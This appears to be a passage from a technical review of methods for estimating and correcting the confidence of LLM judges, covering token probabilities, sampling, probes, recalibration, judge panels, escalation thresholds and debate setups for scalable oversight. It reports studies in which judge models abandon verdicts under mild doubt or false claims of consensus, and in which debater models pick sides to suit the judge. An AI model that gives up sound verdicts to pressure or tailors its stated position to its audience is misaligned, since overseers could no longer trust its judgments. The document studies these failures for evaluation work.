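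Better calibration doesn't make stated confidence better at picking out errors. Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed had GPT-4.1-mini check generated text against several criteria, using data from the company's own system. Token probabilities had the higher AUROC on three of the four criteria where the team tried both methods. For whether the text had picked out relevant skills, the AUROC was 0.84 for token probabilities and 0.61 for stated confidence.

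On public benchmarks, though, the same judge's token probabilities were close to useless. Qi and colleagues asked for the verdict in JSON, and at least 99.4% of the probabilities were above 0.999. The probabilities had an AUROC between 0.37 and 0.52 on three benchmarks. Token probabilities are worth checking when available, but they need testing on labelled data before anyone relies on them.

### Why written reasoning makes a judge look surer

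Many judges write an explanation before the verdict. This can improve the verdict, but it also changes what the token probability means. If r stands for each explanation the judge might write, then the overall chance that it ends up choosing A is

P(A) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(A | r)

Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of writing an explanation that favors A and a 30% chance of writing one that favors B, and either explanation makes the matching verdict almost certain. Before the judge starts writing, the chance of a verdict for A is 70%. Once it has written an explanation, the token probability of A is close to 1 or close to 0, and no longer reflects the chance that a different explanation would have led to the opposite verdict.

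Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that the judge's verdict distribution was narrower with an explanation than without one in every setting they measured. When GPT-4o chose between two answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation of its verdict distribution, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.318 to 0.215.

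The narrowing throws away information that a judge's scores could supply. Suppose a judge scores two answers separately from 1 to 5. It gives answer A a 40% chance of a 5, 30% of a 4 and 30% of a 3, and answer B a 40% chance of a 5, 30% of a 2 and 30% of a 1. The most likely score is 5 for both, so a judge that reports only that score declares a tie. But the mean scores are 4.1 for A and 2.9 for B, which favors A.

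Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the mean gave more accurate verdicts than the most likely value in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges. Ties explain much of the difference. On a scale from 1 to 9, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and in those pairs the mean was higher for the right answer 69% of the time. When the judges scored without giving explanations, using the mean raised Llama's accuracy from 72.2% to 79.3% and GPT-4o's from 84.0% to 88.0%.

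The two distributions also give a confidence directly. In the example above, if the scores are independent, A beats B with probability 0.60, ties with probability 0.16 and loses with probability 0.24. Counting ties as half gives a 68% chance that A is better. With GPT-4o, confidence computed this way had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.118 for the most likely score.

Dropping the explanation helped when judges gave scores, but small judges that had to name the better of two answers often needed to explain first. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on MT-Bench when it gave no explanation. The four judges are older models, and current reasoning models may gain more from thinking first.

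### Asking more than once

Repeated sampling can reveal some of the uncertainty that is missing from a single explanation. The usual procedure is to run the same prompt about ten times, with enough randomness for the explanations to differ, and use the share of runs that agree with the majority as the confidence. Radharapu and colleagues tried 5 to 30 samples and chose 10, with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 0.7.

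Ten samples give only a coarse estimate of confidence. A judge that would choose A 90% of the time returns ten identical verdicts about 35% of the time, and identical verdicts count as complete confidence. The runs can also all agree on a wrong verdict, as in the earlier example of Claude Sonnet 4. In the study by Tian and colleagues, ten samples gave a higher calibration error than the judge's stated confidence for nine of the 14 judges.

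Sampling did help some judges. DeepSeek-R1's error fell from 0.12 to 0.07, and the error of two smaller models trained on its output also fell. These models write long chains of reasoning that can differ between samples, which may make their disagreements more informative. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, got slightly worse. Sampling may also suit questions of taste. On human preferences, Radharapu and colleagues found that it cut Qwen 32B's calibration error to 0.065, a third of the error with stated confidence.

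Different models are less likely to share a mistake than repeated runs of one model. In Tian and colleagues' study, a majority vote among judges was right on 80.0% of pairs with an error of 0.11, slightly better than the best stated confidence from a single judge. They then had one more model make the final decision based on the judges' verdicts and explanations. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy reached 86.3% and the error fell to 0.06. But DeepSeek-R1 sampled ten times on its own reached 85.4% and 0.07, only three fewer correct pairs out of 350. The result also depended heavily on which model made the final decision, since accuracy stayed at 49.7% with GPT-4o.

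### Looking for contradictions in the judge's checks

Some judges check a text claim by claim against a source, which leaves a written record that can be compared with the verdict. The VERDI method scores that record without running the judge again.

Qi and colleagues give an example in which a judge checks a description of a job candidate against a résumé. It confirms five years of Python experience, finds no evidence that the candidate led a team of 12, and confirms a certificate. It therefore rejects the description. VERDI takes three main measurements from a record like this:

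- the share of steps whose conclusions support the verdict
- the share of claims on the majority side, here two out of three
- the share of quotations in the record that really appear in the source, weighted by length

It adds simple counts, such as the length of the record and the number of hedging words, and uses labelled verdicts to fit a formula that turns all of these inputs into a confidence number.

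The example also shows a problem with the first measurement. Only the missing team supports rejection, so by definition the share should be one in three, although Qi and colleagues give two in three. Both figures are low, yet the rejection is plainly right, because one invented claim is enough to justify it. A low share is a warning sign only if the verdict is supposed to follow the majority of the steps.

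On three benchmarks, VERDI had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini. With three Qwen3.5 models, it scored 0.56 to 0.70. Those models' token probabilities scored 0.32 to 0.49, so they tended to be higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones.

This comparison gives VERDI a slightly unfair advantage. VERDI uses labels to fit its formula, and anyone with the same labels could see that the token probabilities tend to be higher when the judge is wrong. Reversing them turns an AUROC of 0.325 into 0.675, which beats VERDI's 0.637 for Qwen3.5-27B on one benchmark. VERDI stays ahead in the other five comparisons, but in one its lead is only 0.04, with an uncertainty of ±0.19.

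With a single call, VERDI scored higher than a method that samples five chains of reasoning. On the same 500 items, VERDI scored 0.74 for fact-checking and 0.67 for summaries, while the sampling method scored 0.58 and 0.65. But much of VERDI's signal comes from the simple counts. On summaries, the counts alone scored 0.63 and the full set scored 0.64. Counts fitted to one task did not carry over to others.

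The method also misses errors that the judge argues for consistently. In 59% of wrong fact-checking verdicts, at least 80% of the judge's steps supported the verdict. VERDI does not apply to pairwise judging, because there are no separate claims to check against a source.

### Training a probe on the judge's internals

A network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it produces each token. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with the weights fitted to predict something. Radharapu and colleagues fitted a probe to the activations at the last token of the judge's output to predict whether the verdict was right, minimizing the Brier score. This leaves the judge unchanged. The probe requires access to the model's weights and a labelled training set (theirs had about 23,000 pairs), but running it takes roughly a tenth of the compute of taking ten samples.

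The probes worked well on JudgeBench, which was not in their training data, but mostly did worse than stated confidence on the easier RewardBench. The table gives the calibration error for two of the judges.

| Judge and benchmark | Stated | Ten samples | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
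| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On RewardBench, the easy questions help the stated confidence numbers, while the probes are too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues see this caution as an advantage where a wrong approval would do serious harm. But it is still an error, and on easy material it would send many sound verdicts to a person for unnecessary review.

A probe can also predict which answer is better without using the judge's verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tried this with 50 judges on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part makes the worse answer look better on the surface. The judges' verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, while probes on their activations reached 84.6%. A rule that always prefers the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%, so the probes could have succeeded largely by learning about length. The probes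 still reached 68.6% after the influence of length and eight other surface features was removed, compared with 50.7% for probes fitted to shuffled labels. The activations therefore held information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

The advantage was much smaller elsewhere. On JudgeBench the probes scored 54.8% and the verdicts 54.5%, and on two sets where judges scored single answers the probes gave no gain. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest quickly testing, before building a probe, how well length alone predicts the human label. Across their eight benchmarks, probes gave a clear gain when length alone predicted the label with about 75% accuracy or more.

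They also point out that finding information in a judge's activations does not show that the judge used it. A probe's output is perhaps better understood as a second opinion based on those activations than as the judge's own confidence. This distinction makes no difference when deciding which verdicts to recheck. On LLMBar, the probe's confidence was much better than the judge's own at identifying verdicts to set aside.

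### Challenging the verdict

A judge that gives up its verdict when someone disagrees may not have been confident in it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tests this with nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tasks include deciding whether a text is harmful, toxic or written by AI, and most items are borderline.

The researchers first tested changes that should not affect a verdict. They repeated the prompt ten times at temperature 0, repeated it with random characters added, and swapped the order of two opposing arguments. They avoided paraphrases because rewording a question can change its meaning. In these tests, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts.

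They then challenged the verdict in four ways: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, and a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. In one set of runs, they repeated the same challenge for ten turns. In another, a second model tried to persuade the judge and adapted its arguments to the judge's replies. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed on yes-or-no scales.

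| Challenge | After one turn | After ten turns |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 14.0% | 26.7% |
| Counterargument | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| Expert authority | 21.5% | 26.0% |
| False consensus | 32.3% | 43.5% |
| Adaptive persuader | 30.5% | 54.5% |

How consistently a model judged repeated items was a poor guide to whether it would keep its verdicts under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed the fewest verdicts under the meaningless variations, at 2%, but gave up 44% under sustained pressure. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the items were selected to be borderline. On one dataset, a sample chosen without that selection gave rates about 5 to 13 percentage points lower for everything except the persuader.

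A judge may change its verdict after a challenge because its confidence was low, because the challenge gave it new information, or because it simply complied.

Compliance clearly explains some of the changes in verdict. Mild doubt contains no information about the item, yet it changed one verdict in seven immediately and more when repeated. The false consensus is harder to interpret. It gives no reasons, but three independent reviewers would be real evidence if they existed, and the judge can't check whether they do. A sensible judge might well change its verdict. Still, it is not a good sign that claiming a consensus worked better than giving an argument.

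There is also evidence that low confidence contributes to verdict changes. Verdicts changed more on items where the nine judges had disagreed before any challenge, with an average correlation of 0.59 in magnitude. Agreement between different judges predicted changes better than one judge's consistency over repeated runs (0.42) or across orders (0.37). So the judges tended to give in on hard questions rather than at random.

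Learning from the challenge looks less common. On tasks with reference labels, 56 to 63% of the changes under scripted challenges moved away from the label, as did 70% of those under the persuader. The challenges always argued against the first verdict, right or wrong, so a judge had to tell good objections from bad ones to benefit. Changes were significantly more often towards the label in only three of 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge.

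Whether a judge yields to a challenge can help identify doubtful verdicts, even when the challenge lowers the judge's accuracy. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 verdicts right. When challenged, it gives up 20% of its right verdicts and 40% of its wrong ones, which makes 16 harmful changes and 8 helpful ones. Its accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. But 84% of the verdicts it kept were right (64 of 76), whereas only 67% of the verdicts it gave up had originally been right (16 of 24).

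In practice, this means keeping the original verdict and treating a change as a reason to recheck it. This works only if the judge gives up wrong verdicts more readily than right ones, which has to be measured on labelled examples. The share of changes that are harmful doesn't show this, because a judge that starts out mostly right has more right verdicts to lose. A better test of whether a judge updates well would compare its responses to sound and unsound objections of similar length and tone.

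### Which method to use

| Available access | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text output, one call | Ask for the probability that A is better, or that the answer is correct | Numbers too high and sensitive to wording |
| Text output, several calls | Ask several different models, or sample one reasoning model about ten times | Shared or repeated mistakes |
| Written checks against a source, with labels | VERDI | Consistent but wrong reasoning |
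| Token probabilities | Use the whole distribution over scores, with no explanation first | Probabilities stuck near 0 or 1 |
| Model weights, with labels | A probe on the activations | Wrong level of confidence when difficulty changes |

Most people can realistically choose only between the methods in the first two rows, because the strongest models are available only through a company's service. A stated probability is the sensible starting point. Extra calls are better used on different models than on repeating one, unless a test shows that the judge's disagreements with itself are informative. Challenges are probably best kept for important verdicts, because they require a conversation, which costs more, and can make the judge abandon a correct answer.

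For difficult material, a probe is the most promising option if you have the judge's weights and a few thousand labelled verdicts. For easy material, the judge's stated confidence may already be good enough. Testing the methods on a few hundred labelled examples from the actual task is a better guide than a published comparison, because the ranking of methods changed with the judge, the benchmark and the measure in almost every study.

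## Correcting the confidence with labelled examples

If a judge's confidence is too high by a predictable amount, the remedy that takes the least computation is to correct the number afterwards. Recalibration uses verdicts with known reference labels to fit a function from stated confidence to observed accuracy, then applies it to later verdicts. The fit takes a moment on an ordinary computer and needs no further calls to a model, whereas a debate requires advocates to write speeches for every item and the judge to read them. The fair comparison for a debate is therefore the same judge working alone, recalibrated on the same labels, because a debate that beats the uncorrected judge may still do no better than recalibration.

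### What the methods fit

Most methods work on log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x).

| Method | Corrected confidence | What the labels determine |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(p)/T) | T |
| Platt scaling | σ(a · logit(p) + b) | a and b |
| Beta calibration | σ(a · ln p + b · ln(1 − p) + c) | a, b and c |
| Isotonic regression | a staircase that never falls | the height and width of every step |

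For the first three, software picks the values that give the lowest log loss on the labelled verdicts. A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. Platt scaling can also shift all the confidences up or down. Beta calibration has separate slopes for the two ends of the scale, which helps if a judge is overconfident when it approves answers but not when it rejects them. With b = −a, beta calibration reduces to Platt scaling.

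Isotonic regression sorts the verdicts by confidence and merges neighboring groups wherever accuracy falls as confidence rises, instead of fitting a formula. If equal numbers of verdicts at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 are right 60%, 75% and 65% of the time, it corrects the confidence to 60% for the lowest group and 70% for the other two.

More flexible methods need more labels. A few dozen are enough for a rough estimate of a single temperature. Isotonic regression estimates each step only from the verdicts on that step. If a step has ten verdicts and eight are right, the true rate could easily be 25 percentage points away from 80%, so isotonic regression usually makes sense only with several hundred labels.

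A strictly increasing correction doesn't change the ranking of verdicts by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. Isotonic regression can give two confidence levels the same corrected value, but it never reverses their order. This holds when the correction is applied to confidence in the verdict. A correction to the probability that answer A is better can reverse the verdict itself, for example by moving that probability from 0.55 to 0.45.

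### Correcting a confidence of 0.95

The judge in the earlier example gave 100 verdicts. It was right on 80% of the 60 it gave with 0.95 confidence and 60% of the 40 it gave with 0.65 confidence.

The best single temperature is about 2.09. It changes 0.95 to 0.80 and 0.65 to 0.57, and lowers the Brier score from 0.2065 to 0.1923. Platt scaling has two parameters for two groups, so it can match both exactly. With a = 0.42 and b = 0.14, it gives 0.80 and 0.60, the relabeled values that scored 0.1920 earlier, so temperature scaling alone achieves almost all of the gain. Isotonic regression gives the same two values as Platt scaling directly.

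After the correction, the judge still has 28 wrong verdicts. Twelve of them now have a confidence of 0.80, the same as the 48 right verdicts in their group, so the confidence can't be used to tell them apart. The 0.80 is an estimate from 60 labels, uncertain by about 0.10 either way.

A one-parameter formula can lower the judge's confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 with almost no computation. A debate between advocates is therefore worth running only if it overturns some of those 12 verdicts or lowers the judge's confidence in them relative to the others.

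### Using a correction on a different task

Labels are often available for one task when the judge is needed for another. In September 2026, Afrin and Shihab published an audit of whether a correction learned on one task still works on another. They used eight tasks of 40 items each, including maths, reading comprehension, summaries and code. A small model answered every item, and the judges saw each answer with a reference and stated the probability that the answer was correct.

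For each judge, a correction was fitted on 24 items from one task and tested on 24 items from another. Eight small judges and 56 ordered pairs of tasks gave 448 transfers. A transfer counted as harmful if the correction made the Brier score worse. Further runs with five more judges and a second answering model brought the total to 1,176 transfers. The table covers the main 448.

| Correction | Labels used for the fit | Average change in Brier score | Harmful transfers |
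|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 24 from another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt | 24 from another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Beta | 24 from another task | −0.046 | 34% |
| Isotonic | 24 from another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature | 168 from all seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Sixteen labels from the right task did better than 168 from other tasks, but the margins of error are wide. The harm rate for Platt scaling could plausibly be from 18% to 48%, and the 9% figure could be as high as 24%.

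The gains are also less impressive than they look. The judges' raw confidence had an average Brier score of 0.414, but reporting 0.5 for every answer would have scored 0.25. The best correction brought the average to about 0.243, so it did little more than remove the judges' unjustified certainty. This probably explains why temperature scaling was the safest method, since a high temperature can only push probabilities towards 0.5. Platt scaling can give worse results than that. In a fifth of the fits its slope was almost zero, so it gave nearly every answer the same probability, roughly the share of correct answers in the first task. If that share is 80% and only 20% of answers in the new task are correct, the Brier score is 0.52.

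Corrections imported from another task were riskier for stronger judges. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, imported Platt scaling did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started with a Brier score of 0.232, it worsened the score by 0.052 on average. Using 16 labels from the target task instead improved the score by the same amount and did no harm in any of the 56 transfers. The Sonnet result covers only one strong judge, with few items per task.

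The difference in accuracy between the two tasks weakly predicted which transfers would fail. In simulations, a formal test based on this difference detected only 13% of bad transfers, even with 1,024 labels. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the labels are better used to fit a new correction.

Fitting to labels from the right task can also make the confidence less accurate. *JEV-as-a-Judge* fitted temperatures for one judge on a few dozen items from each of three benchmarks, then tested them on other items from the same benchmark. Log loss improved from 0.496 to 0.304 on HaluEval, a set of answers to check against evidence, but worsened from 0.449 to 0.475 on JudgeBench and from 0.192 to 0.216 on RewardBench. The fitted temperatures were 4.45, 2.15 and 0.65, so the judge seemed overconfident on the first two benchmarks and underconfident on the third. Some labels therefore have to be held back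 to check the fit.

Recalibration can also change how many answers pass an existing threshold. In the audit, a Platt correction fitted on the other tasks hardly changed the order of the answers, but it cut the share scoring at least 0.5 from 74% to 37%. A system that accepted every answer scoring at least 0.5 would have accepted half as many.

### Calibrating a whole panel

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues for keeping all the judges if labels are available to calibrate their combined vote. The usual advice is to keep only the most accurate ones.

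In theory, a judge with accuracy p should get a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), which is +0.85 for a judge that is right 70% of the time and −0.85 for one that is right 30% of the time. The second judge is just as informative, because one can reverse its votes. Adding a judge can't make an ideal predictor worse, since the predictor could ignore that judge. But this assumes that the judges' reliability is known, and in practice it has to be estimated from a limited number of labels.

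Li tested the idea on four benchmarks with panels of 38 to 174 judges, fitting the weights and a beta calibration on half of each benchmark and testing them on the other half. Before calibration, using only the best judges worked better than using the full panel. On JudgeBench, the top three had a log loss of 0.501, compared with 1.224 for the full panel. After calibration, the full panel beat the top five on all four benchmarks, including by 0.016 to 0.019 on JudgeBench and by 0.006 to 0.013 on RewardBench 2. Li puts the minimum at 30 labels for beta calibration, based on its three parameters, and not for calibration in general.

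These results are hard to believe. A log loss of 0.016 means almost no mistakes, on a benchmark where a majority vote of the same judges was right 70.4% of the time. Li reports that beta calibration raised the accuracy of that majority vote to 100%. The correction uses only the share of votes for each answer, so it can't distinguish between two pairs with the same share. Most likely, nearly all the reference labels had the same value, for instance because the correct answer was always stored in the same position. The correction could then learn to choose that position every time.

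The minimum of 30 is doubtful too. With 20 labels, beta calibration and temperature scaling have the same reported log loss to three decimals on all four benchmarks. The sudden improvement at 30 may have occurred because the software switched from temperature scaling to beta calibration at that point.

Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) report more believable numbers in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*. They combined seven judges and fitted the combination on 20 to 800 labels. Most of their simpler methods give each judge a weight. On LLMBar, the Brier score of the simpler methods fell from 0.229 with 20 labels to 0.186 with 300. On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, it fell only from 0.238 with 50 labels to 0.232 with 400, not far below 0.25, the score from always reporting 0.5. Choosing among the candidate methods and panels took another 200 to 600 labels.

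They also tried a table with a separate estimate for every combination of verdicts. Seven judges that can each answer A, B or tie have 2,187 possible combinations, and most never appear in a small labelled set. The simpler methods beat the table in 16 of 20 comparisons, 11 of them clearly. The table did better with a smaller panel, chosen using held-back labels, than with all seven judges. So whether to keep every judge depends on how much the method has to learn about each one. Keeping weak judges seems reasonable when the method learns only one weight per judge, but the size of the benefit is still unknown.

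### Accepting a verdict or escalating it

Selective evaluation, the rule behind the risk-coverage curve, accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and escalates the rest to a stronger judge or a person. A strictly increasing recalibration keeps the verdicts in the same order, so it changes where to set the threshold but not which errors end up above it.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* measures how much this saves with JEV, a commercial judge that costs less than 1% as much as GPT-6 Astra. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system escalated 31% of 1,610 pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. On two harder sets, it had to escalate 74% of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy and saved only a quarter of the cost.

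The method fails when JEV, the cheap judge, is confidently wrong. Among pairs it judged with at least 0.9 confidence, its error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborately written and 7.9% when the worse answer was. On long answers with no reference to check against, it agreed with the labels only 53.5% of the time while its confidence averaged 0.91, so no confidence threshold would help much there.

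Picking the threshold that looked best on about 100 labelled examples carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Allowing for sampling error cut that risk to about 5%.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turn this caution into a formal guarantee. The user chooses a tolerated rate of disagreement with people, α, and an acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, δ. The procedure then works through a labelled set:

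1. Start with a very high threshold and find the verdicts above it.
2. Count how many disagree with the majority of human raters.
3. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate, the highest rate at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability δ.
4. If the bound is at most α, lower the threshold and repeat. Otherwise stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose α and δ are both 10%. With 5 disagreements among 100 accepted verdicts, the bound is about 9%, so the threshold passes. With 1 disagreement among 20, the observed rate is still 5%, but the bound is about 18%, so the threshold fails. Even with no disagreements, a threshold needs at least 22 accepted verdicts to pass.

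With probability at least 1 − δ, people then agree with at least 1 − α of the verdicts above the chosen threshold. The guarantee is an average over accepted verdicts on items like those in the labelled set, so it doesn't cover each verdict separately. It also concerns agreement with people rather than correctness.

*Trust or Escalate* introduces Simulated Annotators, a method for estimating a judge's confidence. The judge sees a few preferences from one human rater before giving its own probabilities, and this is repeated for each rater, typically five in total. If the probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.7, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.72, the average. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers, the method cut GPT-4-turbo's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised AUROC from 0.642 to 0.723, compared with using token probabilities. Recalibration could not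 have raised AUROC this way. However, the method typically needs five runs per verdict.

When the team replaced the raters' preferences with random ones, the calibration error was still only 0.113 and the AUROC was 0.705. Most of the benefit apparently came from averaging over varied prompts and a smaller part from imitating real people, so the method's name may overstate the role of imitation.

The full system starts with a cheap judge, escalates to a stronger one when the judge is unsure, and gives no verdict if the last judge is also unsure. On summaries, it met a target of 90% agreement in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits and gave a verdict on 55.7% of items. GPT-4-turbo, with a threshold chosen from the observed agreement rate alone, met the target in 47.5% of splits. The judge models are old, but the procedure works with any judge.

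The search assumes that disagreement falls as confidence rises. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement with people did not always rise with confidence, whether confidence was measured by token probabilities or by Simulated Annotators. In principle, this mainly reduces coverage, because a single cluster of confident mistakes can stop the search before it reaches lower thresholds that would have been acceptable. If the thresholds are listed in advance, the first unacceptable one still has at most a δ chance of passing its test, whatever happens at the others.

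Jin and colleagues replace the average over simulated raters with a small neural network. It receives the judge's probabilities under many different sets of example preferences and learns to score verdicts people agreed with above those they rejected. Training counts a pair of these verdicts as an error unless the one people agreed with scores higher by at least a margin γ. With a margin of 0.1, scores of 0.80 and 0.75 count as an error even though they are in the right order. A wider margin gives a stronger guarantee for new items but is harder to satisfy in training, so the method adjusts γ as it trains.

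They report that the learned confidence ranked verdicts better and met target agreement levels more often, with competitive coverage. The theory only bounds how often the network puts a pair in the wrong order. They rely on experiments, not a proof, for the claim that disagreement falls steadily with confidence. The method also needs a lot of computation, since using every subset of three examples from each of five raters takes 35 runs of the judge per verdict.

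### Correcting an average score

Sometimes nobody needs the individual verdicts, only the share of a model's answers that are correct. A judge's known error rates can correct that share directly, much as epidemiologists adjust a survey for false positives. If θ is the true share of correct answers, and the judge approves a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, its overall approval rate is

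r = s · θ + f · (1 − θ)

so

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

This correction doesn't change any verdicts or help find the mistakes. It also requires s and f to be right for the model being tested, but people often estimate them once and apply them to every model.

Suppose model A answers 70% of questions correctly and model B 65%. The judge approves 90% of both models' correct answers. It approves 20% of A's wrong answers but 50% of B's, because B's mistakes are better written. If the labelled sample mixes the two models equally, the shared value of f is about 36%.

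| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share correct | 70% | 65% |
| Judge's approval rate | 69% | 76% |
| Corrected with shared error rates | 61% | 74% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 70% | 65% |

B leads by 7 points in the raw approval rates, and the shared correction widens that lead to 13 points by dividing by s − f. The correction can't restore the right order because it applies the same increasing function to both models. The two corrected scores average 67.5%, which is the true average, so a check on the pooled data would not reveal the error.

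Recalibrating single verdicts can hide the same problem. In this example, about 84% of the approved answers are correct, so a confidence of 0.84 is calibrated for the two models combined. But 91% of A's approved answers are correct, compared with only 77% of B's.

Error rates depend on how answers are written. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, JEV chose the better answer 85.4% of the time when both had the same style, but 76.6% when the worse one was more elaborate.

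Estimating the error rates separately for each model would fix this, but it takes a lot of labels. With 100 labelled wrong answers from B, the estimate of f would be uncertain by about ten points either way. That uncertainty alone would leave B's corrected score anywhere from 53% to 72%, which is too wide a range to settle a five-point difference.

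## Setting up advocates for and against a verdict

Recalibration can lower a judge's confidence, but it can't show which verdicts are wrong. Advocates might do that by pointing out something the judge missed. How well this works depends on several choices in how the debate is set up, some of which can make debate look more effective than it is.

### One answer or two

Advocates can argue over whether a single answer is correct or over which of two answers is better. Arguing over one answer suits training, where the system has to accept or reject whatever the model produced. In the version Elasky and colleagues use, one model proposes a solution and defends it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Arguing over two answers suits rankings and gives each advocate something definite to defend, but the judge has to pick a winner even if both are wrong.

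A judge that compares two answers is also easier to distract. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, BlackboxNLP workshop, 2025) tested judges with both methods on the deliberately misleading part of LLMBar and on ordinary answers from MT-Bench. The table gives the judges' agreement with human labels.

| Judge | Misleading, pointwise | Misleading, pairwise | Ordinary, pointwise | Ordinary, pairwise |
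|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% |

These four judges did worse with pairwise judging than with pointwise scoring on misleading answers, but better on ordinary ones. A fifth, Llama-3.1-8B, did better with pointwise scoring on both. The MT-Bench figures may understate how well pointwise judging works, because the judges gave whole-number scores on that benchmark, and these often tie. The gap on misleading answers was only about two points for GPT-4o, so it may be small in current models.

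In 64 of 100 wrong pairwise verdicts, the judge chose the worse answer even though its own explanation correctly described that answer's flaws. Jeong and colleagues' remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge assess each answer without seeing the other, then compare the two using both assessments. On misleading answers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 68.0% to 78.1% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 48.6% to 70.8%. Asking GPT-4o-mini for both assessments within a single comparison gave only 68.7%, so assessing the answers separately seems to matter. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by about three points.

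Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found a similar weakness by rewriting the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases and pointwise ones in 9%. On pairs built to be equally good, pointwise scores tied at least 85% of the time, but pairwise judges declared ties at most 7% of the time. This doesn't prove that pointwise verdicts are more accurate, since a judge whose scores rarely change will rarely flip its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. Wang and colleagues, who studied judges' score distributions, also cite evidence that pointwise scoring is more vulnerable to adversarial responses.

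A debate over two answers also presents two cases side by side, and the advocates' speeches add the assertive style that distracts a judge. Neither study tested debates, so this risk is an inference, but reducing it takes little effort. The judge can assess each answer alone before reading any speech, and both advocates can have the same word limit. The final question can be whether each answer is correct rather than which side argued better.

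### Assigned or chosen sides

Most experiments assign each advocate a side, so the judge always hears a case against its first impression. But one advocate then has to defend something false, and models trained to be truthful may drift towards their opponent's position. To prevent this, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required every speech to follow a general stance fixed in advance.

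A critic that can agree or disagree doesn't have to invent objections to a good answer, and its agreement is informative too. But if it makes the same mistake as the proposer, the judge receives no objection.

A model that is free to choose which side to defend may not choose the side it believes. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models which side they would defend on 145 moral and opinion questions. The models often switched to the judge's side when the prompt described a judge likely to disagree with them, but rarely switched without that description.

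The models won more debates when they defended their stated beliefs. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge shared those beliefs, since it chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whoever was arguing. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 rated arguments against a model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant than arguments for them, so clarity and relevance are poor guides to which advocate believes its case.

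### What debate has to beat

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments as showing that judges are less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, a condition that makes a large difference to the result.

Suppose the judge is right with probability h when the consultant defends the correct answer, and with probability w when it defends the wrong one. If a coin toss decides the side,

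accuracy = ½ · h + ½ · w

If the consultant chooses its answer and picks the correct one with probability q,

accuracy = q · h + (1 − q) · w

With h = 0.90, w = 0.30 and q = 0.84, the judge scores 60% in the first case and about 80% in the second, though its judging ability is the same in both. A debate that scores 75% would beat the forced consultant by 15 points and lose to the free one by about 5.

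The 0.84 value for q comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which tests ways for weaker models to supervise stronger ones. In that study, the consultant chose the right answer on 84% of text questions for which the judge had the same information as the consultant. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the forced consultant is probably a weak baseline.

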